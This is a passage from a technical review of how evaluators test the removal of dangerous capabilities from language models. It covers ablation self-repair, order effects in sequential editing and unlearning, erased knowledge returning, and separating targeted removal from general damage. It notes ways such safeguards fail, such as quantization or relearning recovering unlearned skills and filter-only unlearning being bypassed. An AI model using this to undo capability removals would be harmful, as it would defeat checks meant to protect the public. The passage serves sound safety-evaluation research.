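Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported it between layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied it more systematically in 2024. They attributed part of the repair to normalization, which rescales the signals inside the model and so changes the strength of whatever remains after an ablation. They attributed another part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

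Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation for why a network seems to repair part of the loss when a component is removed, and that it doesn't require another component to switch on. Suppose that one component raises the correct answer's margin by 3 units, and a second always lowers it by a third of whatever the first supplies. The intact margin is 3 − 1 = 2. When the evaluator removes the first component, the second contributes 0, so the margin is 0. The margin has fallen by 2 although the removed component contributed 3, so the network seems to have repaired a loss of 1, even though the second component still follows the same rule.

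Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight and describe it with a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

*E* is the component's contribution to the margin, and λ is the strength of the main signal. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the evaluator removes the signal, and −1 when the evaluator replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope of *E* with respect to λ. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope passes the signal on.

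They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 smaller units that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On the name-completion task in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads within reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups.

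Some of Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they turned down the primary heads in four equal steps, the output of the backups rose almost linearly, to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above normal. If a head switched on at some threshold, its output would have stayed flat and then jumped, although averaging over eight heads with different thresholds could hide this. When the primary heads were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. Slightly more than half of the recovery therefore came from heads that together had been suppressing the correct answer.

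The two accounts disagree about the mechanism, but the losses fail to add up under either. In the line above, a component contributes own + γ while the signal is intact and only "own" after it has gone. The interaction between the component and the signal is the second contribution minus the first, or −γ, which is positive for every counterweight. In the numerical example, removing the first component gives a loss of 2, removing the counterweight gives a loss of −1 because the margin rises, and removing both gives a loss of 2. The isolated losses add up to 1, half the loss from removing both.

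If the counterweight account is right, though, interactions may be easier to predict. An evaluator could estimate the slope by weakening a component slightly instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues could rank the sizes of the slopes from the model's weights alone, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, but could not tell which slopes were negative. They studied only one kind of question at one position in the text, and chose units that visibly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The response also levels off once the substituted signal is stronger than normal, so the relationship is linear only over a limited range.

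### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both mechanisms on the name-completion task in six models from the Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the result into

harm = deficit − release − backup response − normalization.

The deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and the harm is the fall in the final margin. Release is how much the suppressing heads reduce their suppression. The backup response is the net change in everything else, and the last term is the effect of rescaling.

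For the same deficit of 0.5, the smallest model recovered about 0.55 and ended slightly above its original margin, while the largest stayed about 0.38 below its own. One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release, since its suppressing heads normally lower the margin by about 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model.

The larger models still have backups. In a separate test with a deficit of about 0.85, Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads in the largest model from adjusting, and the harm rose by 0.30. Yet the net response of all that model's remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, was only 0.07, possibly because some heads respond in the wrong direction and cancel part of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

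When Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights at 4-bit precision, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in the OPT family. Removing half of the heads at random produced no steady trend with size, and all of these results come from the same harmless task. If repair hides less of the damage in larger models, isolated losses may understate a component's role less there than in GPT-2-small. The study doesn't establish this, because it didn't compare isolated losses with joint ones, but it does give a reason not to set a tolerance on a small model and apply it to a large one.

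### Parts that are harmless apart and capable together

Components can also interact to produce a capability that none of them has alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with rules of the form "if a system has all of these capabilities, it gains that one". In the paper's travel-booking example, a system can book a flight only after it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements.

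The proof uses three capabilities and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield a forbidden capability *f*. A system that has only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can reach nothing further, so it passes a safety check. A system that combines them reaches *f*. A diagram in which each arrow leads from a single capability to another cannot represent this case, because *f* requires both *u*₁ and *u*₂.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is familiar from logic and computer security, but claims that its formal treatment for AI systems built from separate agents and tools is new. As evidence that such rules matter in practice, Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public tool-use benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often harmless parts combine into a dangerous whole.

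The result is about combinations of agents and tools, so it applies to the parts of one network only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a developer tests two adapters separately and then installs both. Testing each part alone won't reveal a skill that needs both parts, but removing either part will, because the skill disappears. If either part can supply the skill, removing one part at a time won't reveal it, but testing either part alone will.

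The analogy fails in one respect that matters for safety, because removing part of a neural network may create a danger. According to *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), which builds on Spera's definitions, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe in this framework, so removing a capability can never create a danger. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on neural networks, some counterweights suppressed the correct verdict in the intact model, and overriding them raised that verdict's margin. Removing a component that suppresses a hazardous skill could likewise raise a model's dangerous-capability score, even if the original model had passed every test.

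## What changes when each test starts from the already modified model?

When an evaluator switches components off with a gate, the order affects how much of the total loss each one accounts for, but not the final model. When the evaluator edits the weights instead, the order can change the final model too. Many editing methods compute each change from the current model, so an earlier change alters what the next one does. This is called path dependence, and it can affect how much performance the model loses and whether a removed skill stays removed. The experiments on path dependence described here used ordinary facts, news articles and images, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests.

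### A model with two weights

A made-up model with two weights, which start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, can show the effect. Fact A has strength *x* and fact B has strength *x* + *y*, so both depend on *x*. To remove A, the evaluator sets *x* to 0. To remove B, the evaluator subtracts the same amount from both weights until they sum to 0.

| Procedure | Final *x* and *y* | Strength of A | Strength of B |
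|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Remove A, then B | −1.5 and 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Remove B, then A | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compute both removals on the original, then apply them | −2 and 1 | −2 | −1 |

If the evaluator removes B first, the weights become −1 and 1, and a test at that point shows that B is gone. Removing A then raises *x* from −1 to 0, which brings B back to a quarter of its original strength, even though the second removal targeted only A.

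If both removals are computed on the original model, their order doesn't matter, because each is a fixed subtraction. But both facts end up below zero, because neither subtraction accounts for what the other removes. If the facts shared no weight, so that the strength of B were *y* alone, all three procedures would leave both facts at 0.

### The engram claim

In neuroscience, an engram is the physical trace of a memory. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, describe a way to find similar traces in a neural network. Their method runs examples of each concept through the model once and records how they activate the inputs to each layer. If *W* is a layer's table of weights and Σᵢ summarizes the activity for concept *i*, the engram of that concept is

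*W*ᵢ⁺ = *W* Σᵢ (Σ₁ + Σ₂ + ⋯ + Σₙ)†.

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division for tables of numbers. Roughly, each concept gets a share of the weights that matches its share of the activity. To erase a set of concepts, the evaluator adds up their engrams, multiplies the sum by a chosen strength α, and subtracts the result from *W*.

Kwon and colleagues claim that "any subset of memories can be composed or erased through linear arithmetic", with no further training. They treat memories as "independent, manipulable units", so *n* engrams can produce 2ⁿ − 1 edited models, or 1,023 for ten concepts. In an appendix, they also propose that combining two memories "reaches a consistent equilibrium regardless of the learning sequence".

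If this held for a series of edits, an evaluator could measure every removal once on the original model and combine the measurements freely. Some evidence is encouraging. When Kwon and colleagues erased one class of images from a classifier, accuracy on other classes in the same broad category fell by only 0.80 points on average, and accuracy on unrelated classes hardly changed. But each removal started from the intact model, so the result is weak evidence about a series in which each change persists.

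### Testing the claim on a series of removals

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (July 2026), Schessl tested the claim on three small language models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters: Qwen3-0.6B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2-0.5B. Schessl used Kwon and colleagues' software and a removal strength they had chosen for a language-model benchmark, and wrote down four predictions before taking any measurements.

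The test material was six facts with varying degrees of overlap. Two concerned landmarks in Paris (the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre), two concerned landmarks elsewhere (the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate), and two were unrelated to the rest (that the pancreas makes insulin, and that Guido van Rossum created the programming language Python). Schessl removed the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin, in that order, in two ways:

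- **Computed in advance:** extract all three engrams from the intact model, then subtract them one after another.
- **Recomputed:** extract and subtract one engram, then extract the next from the model as it now stands.

The two procedures' final weights differed by 61% to 71% of the size of the whole edit. The claim therefore did not hold for these sequences, since it would require the two models to be nearly the same. The side effects differed too. In Qwen3-0.6B, the damage to the Louvre fact, which Schessl had not removed, was 2.82 nats when the engrams came from the intact model and 6.93 nats when Schessl recomputed them.

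Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer, in logarithmic units called nats. At a loss of 0, the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer a probability of 100%, and each additional nat divides the probability by about 2.7. These losses were measured on a single test sentence per fact and are not step losses.

Order mattered most for facts that overlap. Schessl removed the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders, recomputing each time, and the two resulting models differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the double removal. For the Eiffel Tower and Python, the difference was 47% to 68%. Order also affected the Colosseum, which was not being edited. In Qwen3-0.6B, its prediction loss was 0.85 nats after one order of removing the two Paris landmarks and 6.50 nats after the other. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 43% and 0.15%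 for each token of the correct answer.

Erased knowledge also partly returned. Qwen2-0.5B began with a prediction loss of 0.05 nats on the Eiffel Tower fact, and removing that fact raised the loss to 8.91. Removing the Colosseum fact then lowered it to 5.21, and removing the insulin fact lowered it to 4.85. The probability of each correct token rose about 58-fold across those two later removals, but only from 0.014% to 0.8%, so the fact was still far from recovered. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact fell from 13.20 to 9.88 nats after the insulin removal. TinyLlama's loss changed little, but the model could barely predict the fact before any removals.

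### How much weight the study can bear

The study has a single author and covers one set of six facts in small models. Each number comes from one deterministic run, with no confidence intervals. Schessl tried only one removal strength on all three models, and acknowledges that combining edits should work best when the edits are weaker. Schessl also could not get access to the Llama model that Kwon and colleagues used for their language experiments, so the study did not test it.

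Equal strength settings also produced edits of different sizes. Relative to the original weights, the change in Qwen2-0.5B was about 2.4 times as large as in the other two models. One of the four predictions, that related facts would suffer most, failed in this model. The damage was widespread, and the loss for insulin rose from 2.2 to 15.2 nats after the Colosseum fact was removed. The Eiffel Tower fact also came back most clearly in this model, so part of its return may reflect the general damage.

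Schessl concludes that the results falsify the appendix's hypothesis for sequential editing but don't affect the findings on single edits. That seems fair if "sequential" means recomputing each removal from the already modified model. If all the engrams are computed from the intact model, the order cannot matter, because subtracting fixed amounts gives the same result in any order. An evaluator can therefore avoid order dependence by computing every removal in advance. However, later removals then no longer match the modified model they are applied to, and the approach doesn't work when nobody knows at the start which removals will be needed.

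### How long series of edits destroy a model

Schessl made three removals in a row. Research on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, has tested much longer series of edits. In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that repeated edits eroded basic language understanding, and Akshat Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that models forgot gradually at first and then catastrophically. Success on the edits and performance on unrelated prompts could both fall to zero.

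One explanation is Ren and colleagues' law that distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. A layer's signals vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the scale of the strongest direction was more than 100 million times that of the weakest. If an edit shifts the signal by *c* along a direction where its usual size is *s*, the relative distortion is *c*/*s*, which can be enormous when *s* is tiny. If every edit shifts the signal the same way by 5% of its usual size, twenty edits shift it by 100%.

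Ren and colleagues call this the worst case because edits that push in different directions partly cancel. But they expect that real degradation can be more severe than the law predicts, because the weak directions themselves drift. The link between distortion and behaviour also varies by editing method. For MEMIT and ROME, greater distortion went with less reliable edits (correlations of −0.96 and −0.86). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, which was not statistically significant.

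### Making a series equivalent to one edit

The same edits can do far less harm when they are made all at once instead of one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits when applied one edit at a time. Batch editing, which solves for all the edits together, was still effective after 10,000.

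Their own method makes single edits in sequence but arrives at the batch solution after every step. For each edit, it needs a key *k*, which is the signal that the layer receives when the model reads about the fact, and a residual *r*, the gap between the output that the edit requires and the output of the original layer. Leaving out constants that set the strength of the edit, the batch solution changes the weights by

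Δ = (Σ *r k*ᵀ)(Σ *k k*ᵀ + *C*)⁻¹,

where the sums run over all edits so far and *C* represents the knowledge to be preserved. Both sums are running totals. An editor can add one term to each and solve again, which revises the earlier edits as well as inserting the new one. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, neither do the final weights. In the two-weight model, solving for both removals together gives *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, the result that none of the step-by-step procedures reached.

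Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far the size of the weights can grow over *t* edits.

| How the method treats earlier edits | Growth allowed by the bound | Increase from 100 to 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Proportional to *t* | 100 times |
| Penalizes disturbing them | Proportional to 1 + ln *t* | 1.8 times |
| Solves for all of them again | Constant | None |

In a test on Qwen3-8B, the new method succeeded on 98.8% of edits after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality, which Liu and colleagues define as how often the model keeps its original output on unrelated prompts, was much lower. On one dataset it was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, and on another it stayed near 38%. A model can therefore be stable over a long series of edits and still differ a good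 deal from the original.

The guarantee holds only if the keys and residuals stay fixed, which means computing them on a saved copy of the original model. The edits must also be confined to one layer or treat each layer independently, because editing an early layer would otherwise change the keys of later ones. Rounding errors can accumulate over thousands of updates. The bounds assume that keys and residuals stay within fixed limits, but those limits can grow as a model nears collapse. Most importantly, the bounds restrict the size of the weights, which does not limit how much performance the model can lose.

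### When earlier edits help later ones

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of stability in editors that keep a running average and spread of the signals used to compute each edit, and use them to rescale every new signal. With this "lifelong normalization", the second half of a series of edits succeeded more often when the editor had also made the first half than when it started halfway through, because the early edits had supplied better estimates for the rescaling. On Mistral-7B, their improved method still succeeded on 74.5% of edits after 500,000 of them.

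Path dependence is therefore not always harmful, but the proof of this benefit assumes that all the edits come from one distribution and that the relevant statistics drift more and more slowly as editing continues. Ma and colleagues could not observe the true statistics, so they checked that their running estimates stabilized. A series that removed biological knowledge and then hacking skills might violate the first assumption, although a warm-up on medical facts before unrelated edits changed the results by only 0.43 points on average.

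The bounds also hold only on average, and they limit each update rather than their total. The theory predicts that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. If they do, their squared sizes add, so a hundred times as many updates would move the weights about ten times as far.

Without the normalization, success over 20,000 edits fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same score as the unedited model. Ma and colleagues call this a collapse, but the updates had apparently become too weak to have any effect, rather than destroying the model. An evaluator who checked only whether general performance had survived would miss this failure.

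Such findings depend heavily on the setting, as the results for AlphaEdit show. Ren and colleagues found that its success rate stayed steady as edits accumulated, while Liu and colleagues saw it fail after about 2,000 edits. In Ma and colleagues' tests, after 20,000 edits to the same kind of facts, it scored 86% on Llama-3-8B and zero on Mistral-7B. Anyone claiming that a method tolerates a long series of edits needs to specify at least the model, the type of edit and the number of edits.

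### Repeated unlearning

Most knowledge edits insert a new fact. Unlearning is closer to removing a dangerous capability, because it aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning for language models, states that a series of unlearning requests should give the same result in any order, and that a new request should not undo earlier unlearning or damage general ability.

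Several methods fail these requirements in image classifiers. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed nine classes of images from a classifier, three at a time. They call the return of a class removed earlier "forgetting reversal" and the gradual loss of everything else "knowledge erosion". The table gives average accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes.

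| Method | First three classes, after round 1 | Same classes, after round 2 | Remaining classes, after round 1 | Remaining classes, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0% | 0% | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| SSD | 6.1% | 6.2% | 68.5% | 53.8% |

NegGrad trains the model to make errors on the unwanted classes. After the second round, the model had regained most of its ability to recognize the first three, though the results varied widely between runs. SalUn, which retrains selected weights on random labels, is perhaps more troubling for an evaluator, because checking only the general score would have missed the change. Accuracy on the first three classes rose from about 1% to 16%, while accuracy on the remaining classes stayed almost the same. SSD alters weights that matter mainly for the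 unwanted data. Accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed near 6%, but accuracy on the remaining classes had fallen to 37.9% after the third round.

Park and colleagues propose a method that avoided both problems on CIFAR-100 and on a set of faces labelled by identity. It did less well on a third dataset, where the model estimated people's ages and had to forget particular people. A model retrained without those people could still guess many of their ages, so the target accuracy was not zero. But accuracy on people the model had already forgotten rose from 72% after the first round to 79% after the third, while the retrained model ended at 67%.

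*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes "cascading degradation", in which a series of unlearning tasks harms a language model more when each task starts from the already modified model than when each starts from the original. It also proves, under its assumptions, that an earlier task makes later related tasks change the weights more. The tolerance an evaluator sets from tests on fresh copies may therefore be too optimistic when changes carry over from one test to the next.

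*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives figures for four successive requests to forget news articles. With a standard method called SimNPO, the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell 37%, from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. An extra training term cut that drop to 3%, but the forgetting score then weakened by 28%, so the overall results of the two versions were close. With a weaker version of this term, the retained-knowledge score was 0.473 after the first request, almost identical to the standard method's, but fell to 0.103 by the third. An evaluator could not have predicted this fall from the first result.

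Repeated modification does not always cause large errors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that errors too small to matter in one round can accumulate, but its own method stayed close to a retrained model on the forgotten material through five rounds of 80 examples each. *CURaTE* (2026) leaves the weights alone, so no weight changes can accumulate. It stores each request to forget, compares new questions with the stored requests, and makes the system refuse when they are similar enough. The knowledge remains in the model, however, and anyone who can run the model without the filter can still access that knowledge.

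### How long does "capability absent" last?

A test that finds no dangerous capability applies only to the weights tested. If the evaluator then changes the model for another reason, the finding may no longer hold. In the running example, removing the capability lowers the score from 80% to 50%, ten points below the 60% threshold. If the score later rose by ten points, the model would be back at the threshold, even if every test had been accurate when the evaluator ran it.

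Schessl recommends verifying an erasure again after every later edit, unless the editing method guarantees stability. If ten removals each target a different skill, checking every skill removed so far at each step takes 1 + 2 + ⋯ + 10 = 55 tests instead of 10. An evaluator who will release only the final model can run just ten tests at the end, one for each skill, but needs to run them on exactly the version that users will receive.

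OpenAI's footnote ordinarily spares fine-tuned and quantized versions of a model below the High threshold from additional safety measures. This exemption is easier to defend if the original model never learned the relevant skill. If the model is below the threshold because someone removed the skill, a routine change may bring some of it back. *FIT to Forget* (2026) lists quantization among the ways an attacker might recover what a model has supposedly unlearned.

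## After several removals, has the dangerous capability gone or is the whole model weaker?

A dangerous-capability score can fall because the removals took out the hazardous skill or because they weakened the whole model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case of general damage. Switching off a single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, from 72.5% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. The model's score on school mathematics also fell, from 78.5% to 1.2%, and it answered every question in one coding set with the same function for finding prime numbers. An evaluator who saw only the WMDP score could have mistaken this damage for a successful removal.

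The evaluator uses the general score to check whether the removals have weakened the whole model. When both the general score and the dangerous-capability score fall, the evaluator has to work out how much of the drop in the dangerous-capability score comes from general damage.

### Dividing a loss between two causes

Suppose a model's dangerous-capability score has fallen from 60% to 45% after ten removals, and its general score from 80% to 68%. To find out how selective the removals were, the evaluator predicts what the dangerous-capability score would be if the removals had only weakened the model as a whole.

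| Assumption about general damage | Predicted score | Unexplained fall |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests lose the same number of points | 60 − 12 = 48% | 3 points |
| Both tests keep the same fraction of their score | 60 × 68/80 = 51% | 6 points |
| Both tests keep the same fraction of their score above a 25% chance level | 52.4% | 7.4 points |

If the evaluator had decided beforehand to count an unexplained fall of at least five points as selective removal, the additive and multiplicative rules would lead to opposite conclusions, because the two tests start from different scores. With 400 questions per test, the unexplained fall also has a standard error of roughly four to five points, so neither a 3-point nor a 6-point fall is clearly different from zero.

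Both rules also assume that the two tests are equally sensitive to damage. If the dangerous-capability test is *s* times as sensitive on a logarithmic scale, general damage alone leaves 0.85^*s* of its score. The model kept 45/60, or 75%, of its score. General damage would fully explain this drop if *s* were about 1.8, but would explain less than 5 of the 15 points lost if *s* were 0.5. Ratios of this size are plausible, since Wang and Bagci found similar ones just from changing the answer format.

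Removing five random attention heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 6 points on school mathematics but only 0.2 points on MMLU. An evaluator can therefore measure the relative sensitivity of two tests, instead of assuming it, by damaging copies of the model in ways unrelated to the hazardous skill and recording how far each score falls.

### Capability removed against performance kept

Testing the model after every removal gives a curve instead of one pair of scores. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* provides the data for one such curve, from removing up to five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The general score is the average of four tests of language and knowledge.

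| Heads removed | School mathematics | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | – |
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 47.8% | −0.1 points |
| 3 | 44.7% | −0.4 points |
| 4 | 38.9% | −0.5 points |
| 5 | 30.1% | −1.1 points |

The mathematics score fell by 48 points while the general score barely changed, as we would expect from selective removal. General damage would have lowered both scores, by amounts that depend on each test's sensitivity.

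Looking only at the target score can make a destructive method seem better than it is. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) compared several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which started with almost equal scores on the material to forget (49.8) and the material to keep (50.2). One method, NPO, lowered the forget score by 22.9 points and the keep score by 15.8. A gentler method, GD, lowered them by 6.3 and 1.5. NPO seems almost four times as effective on the forget score alone, but subtracting the general damage leaves about 7 points for NPO and 5 for GD. The additive and multiplicative rules give nearly the same result here because the starting scores are so close.

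Many methods face a trade-off between removing a capability and preserving the rest of the model. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the method that made the model forget most also halved its score on BBH, a general test. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) warns that stronger settings often "break" the model. However, its own method reduced accuracy on the target facts to zero, while accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%.

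A fairer comparison holds general performance constant. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by mixing the weights from before and after the removal:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

The evaluator lowers α until performance on other material is close to its original level, then measures how much forgetting remains. *GRU* (2025) applies this procedure with retention targets of 85%, 90% and 95%. The model in the example above keeps 85% of its general score, so it would meet only the lowest target.

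*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) combines the percentage changes in the dangerous-capability and general scores into one number, giving them equal weight. This makes methods easy to rank but hides how much general ability the model lost. A model that lost 25% of its dangerous-capability score and 15% of its general score would tie with one that lost 10% of the first and none of the second.

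### Training knowledge into removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prepared for the removal during training. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using biology as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could update only these reserved weights. For a sample of other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on unlabelled articles could update all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

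They measured prediction loss, because a model this small can't give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

| Training method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |
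| Leaving out biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and related articles | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The penalties are negative because the filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time saved. The removal looks precise if the general score covers culture, history and geography, but much less so if it covers medicine and chemistry. For a biological-weapons test, a developer probably most wants to keep legitimate medical knowledge, so the general score should include it.

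### Relearning as a check on removal

Even a good curve can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or stopped using it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) finds that a model can suppress its answers to certain forms of a question while keeping the knowledge behind them, so existing tests may overestimate forgetting. Evaluators can also test relearning by training the modified model on some of the removed material and measuring how quickly the skill comes back. A fast recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

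Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on equal parts biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50 steps. The model trained with their own method needed 350, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the model trained with only biology articles removed needed 325.

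Slow relearning could also mean that the whole model has become worse at learning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that general loss roughly matched that of the model with removable weights. The model with removable weights still took about as long to recover as the one trained without biology articles, so general weakness probably doesn't explain the result. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the removal had erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

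Shilov and colleagues repeated the main experiment with military topics in a separate model, so their results don't show whether the penalties add up when two subjects are removed from the same model, or whether one removal makes another easier to reverse. The evaluator would need to repeat the relearning test after the last change in a series, since later edits can bring back erased knowledge.

### Finding skills in attention heads

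*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* looks for skills in trained models. It covers six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and four skills: mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. The method switches off many random sets of attention heads and uses regression to estimate how much each one contributes to a skill. The regression assumes that the heads' effects roughly add up, and treats interactions between them as noise.

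Removing the five highest-ranked heads lowered the target score by between 7 and 80 points on average, depending on the model and skill, while the general score fell by at most 3.7. But an average can hide a large loss on one test. Removing Qwen-2.5-7B's coding heads lowered its general score by 3.7 points, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, by 9.

The same study also used WMDP to try to locate hazardous knowledge, but the method largely failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered scores by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, one head had a very large effect, but the effect was not specific to hazardous knowledge. The table compares this head with one in the larger model that affects many tasks.

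| Head switched off in | Target test | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | WMDP biology: 64.5% → 24.4% | 60.4% → 24.5% | 70.5% → 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics: 78.5% → 1.3% | 68.0% → 67.8% | 79.3% → 31.5% |

An evaluator would conclude that the first head held hazardous biology if HellaSwag were the only general score, and that the second held mathematics if MMLU were. According to the study, the head in the smaller model may support knowledge questions in multiple-choice format. If so, the knowledge may still be present and might show up in written answers.

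The study removed the five heads for a skill together, but did not remove the heads for one skill and then those for another. It also reports no relearning test. Its results support the idea that some skills depend on a few heads, but not the idea that an evaluator could use this method to remove several hazardous skills one after another.

### Removing 24 capabilities separately

*SCALPEL* made each of its 24 removals by training a small adapter on the original model. The training made the model less able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and penalized any effect on ordinary text. To check for general damage, the study measured an overall capability score on all 24 tasks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

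Perplexity is exp(*L*), where *L* is the average prediction loss per token in nats. A perplexity of 11 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The original model had a perplexity of 11.12 and an overall capability score of 0.497.

| Capability removed | Accuracy on that task | Perplexity afterwards | Overall capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
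| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Memory and context | 75.0% → 41.7% | 18.01 | 0.422 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Removing mathematics barely changed perplexity or overall capability. Trying to remove language generation more than quadrupled perplexity, yet the model still answered 77.8% of the target questions correctly. According to *SCALPEL*, such abilities are harder to isolate because they rely on widely shared parts of the network. Perplexity can also miss damage. Removing common sense reasoning raised it by only 12% but reduced overall capability by 24%, the largest drop for any task.

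*SCALPEL* defines accuracy as how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a given wrong one, so a model with no knowledge should score about 50%. The mathematics score of 0% may mean that the adapter taught the model to prefer wrong answers, which would require it to still distinguish them from right ones. A relearning test could help show whether the knowledge remains, but *SCALPEL* does not report one.

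The study also doesn't combine any removals. The 24 separate changes in overall capability add up to a loss of about 0.59, more than the original score of 0.497. Multiplying together the fractions of the score kept after each removal would instead leave about 27% of it. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for a model with all 24 adapters, because the adapters might interfere with one another or affect the same weights. The study shows that some capabilities can be suppressed individually with little measured loss of overall capability, but it doesn't show how many a model could lose before it became useless.

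### Switching off several capabilities in one model

The closest thing to a test of several removals is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on removable weights. The researchers gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module learned mainly from text on its own subject, and the developer can switch any combination of them on or off after training. Subjects removed this way were harder to relearn than subjects removed by ordinary unlearning, at least for an attacker with only about half a million tokens of training text.

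In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. Performance on the core material stayed roughly constant, at the level an ordinary model reaches with about 88% of the training compute. As the number of topics grew, performance on the removed topics rose modestly, both before and after relearning, so removal became slightly less complete.

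These experiments also show why a model need not score zero on a capability that has been removed. With four removable topics, the model did as well on one switched-off topic as an ordinary model given 61% of the training. A model that had never seen stories on that topic did as well as an ordinary model given 65%, because general storytelling skill carries over. The right target for a removal is therefore the score of a model that never learned the material, when one is available.

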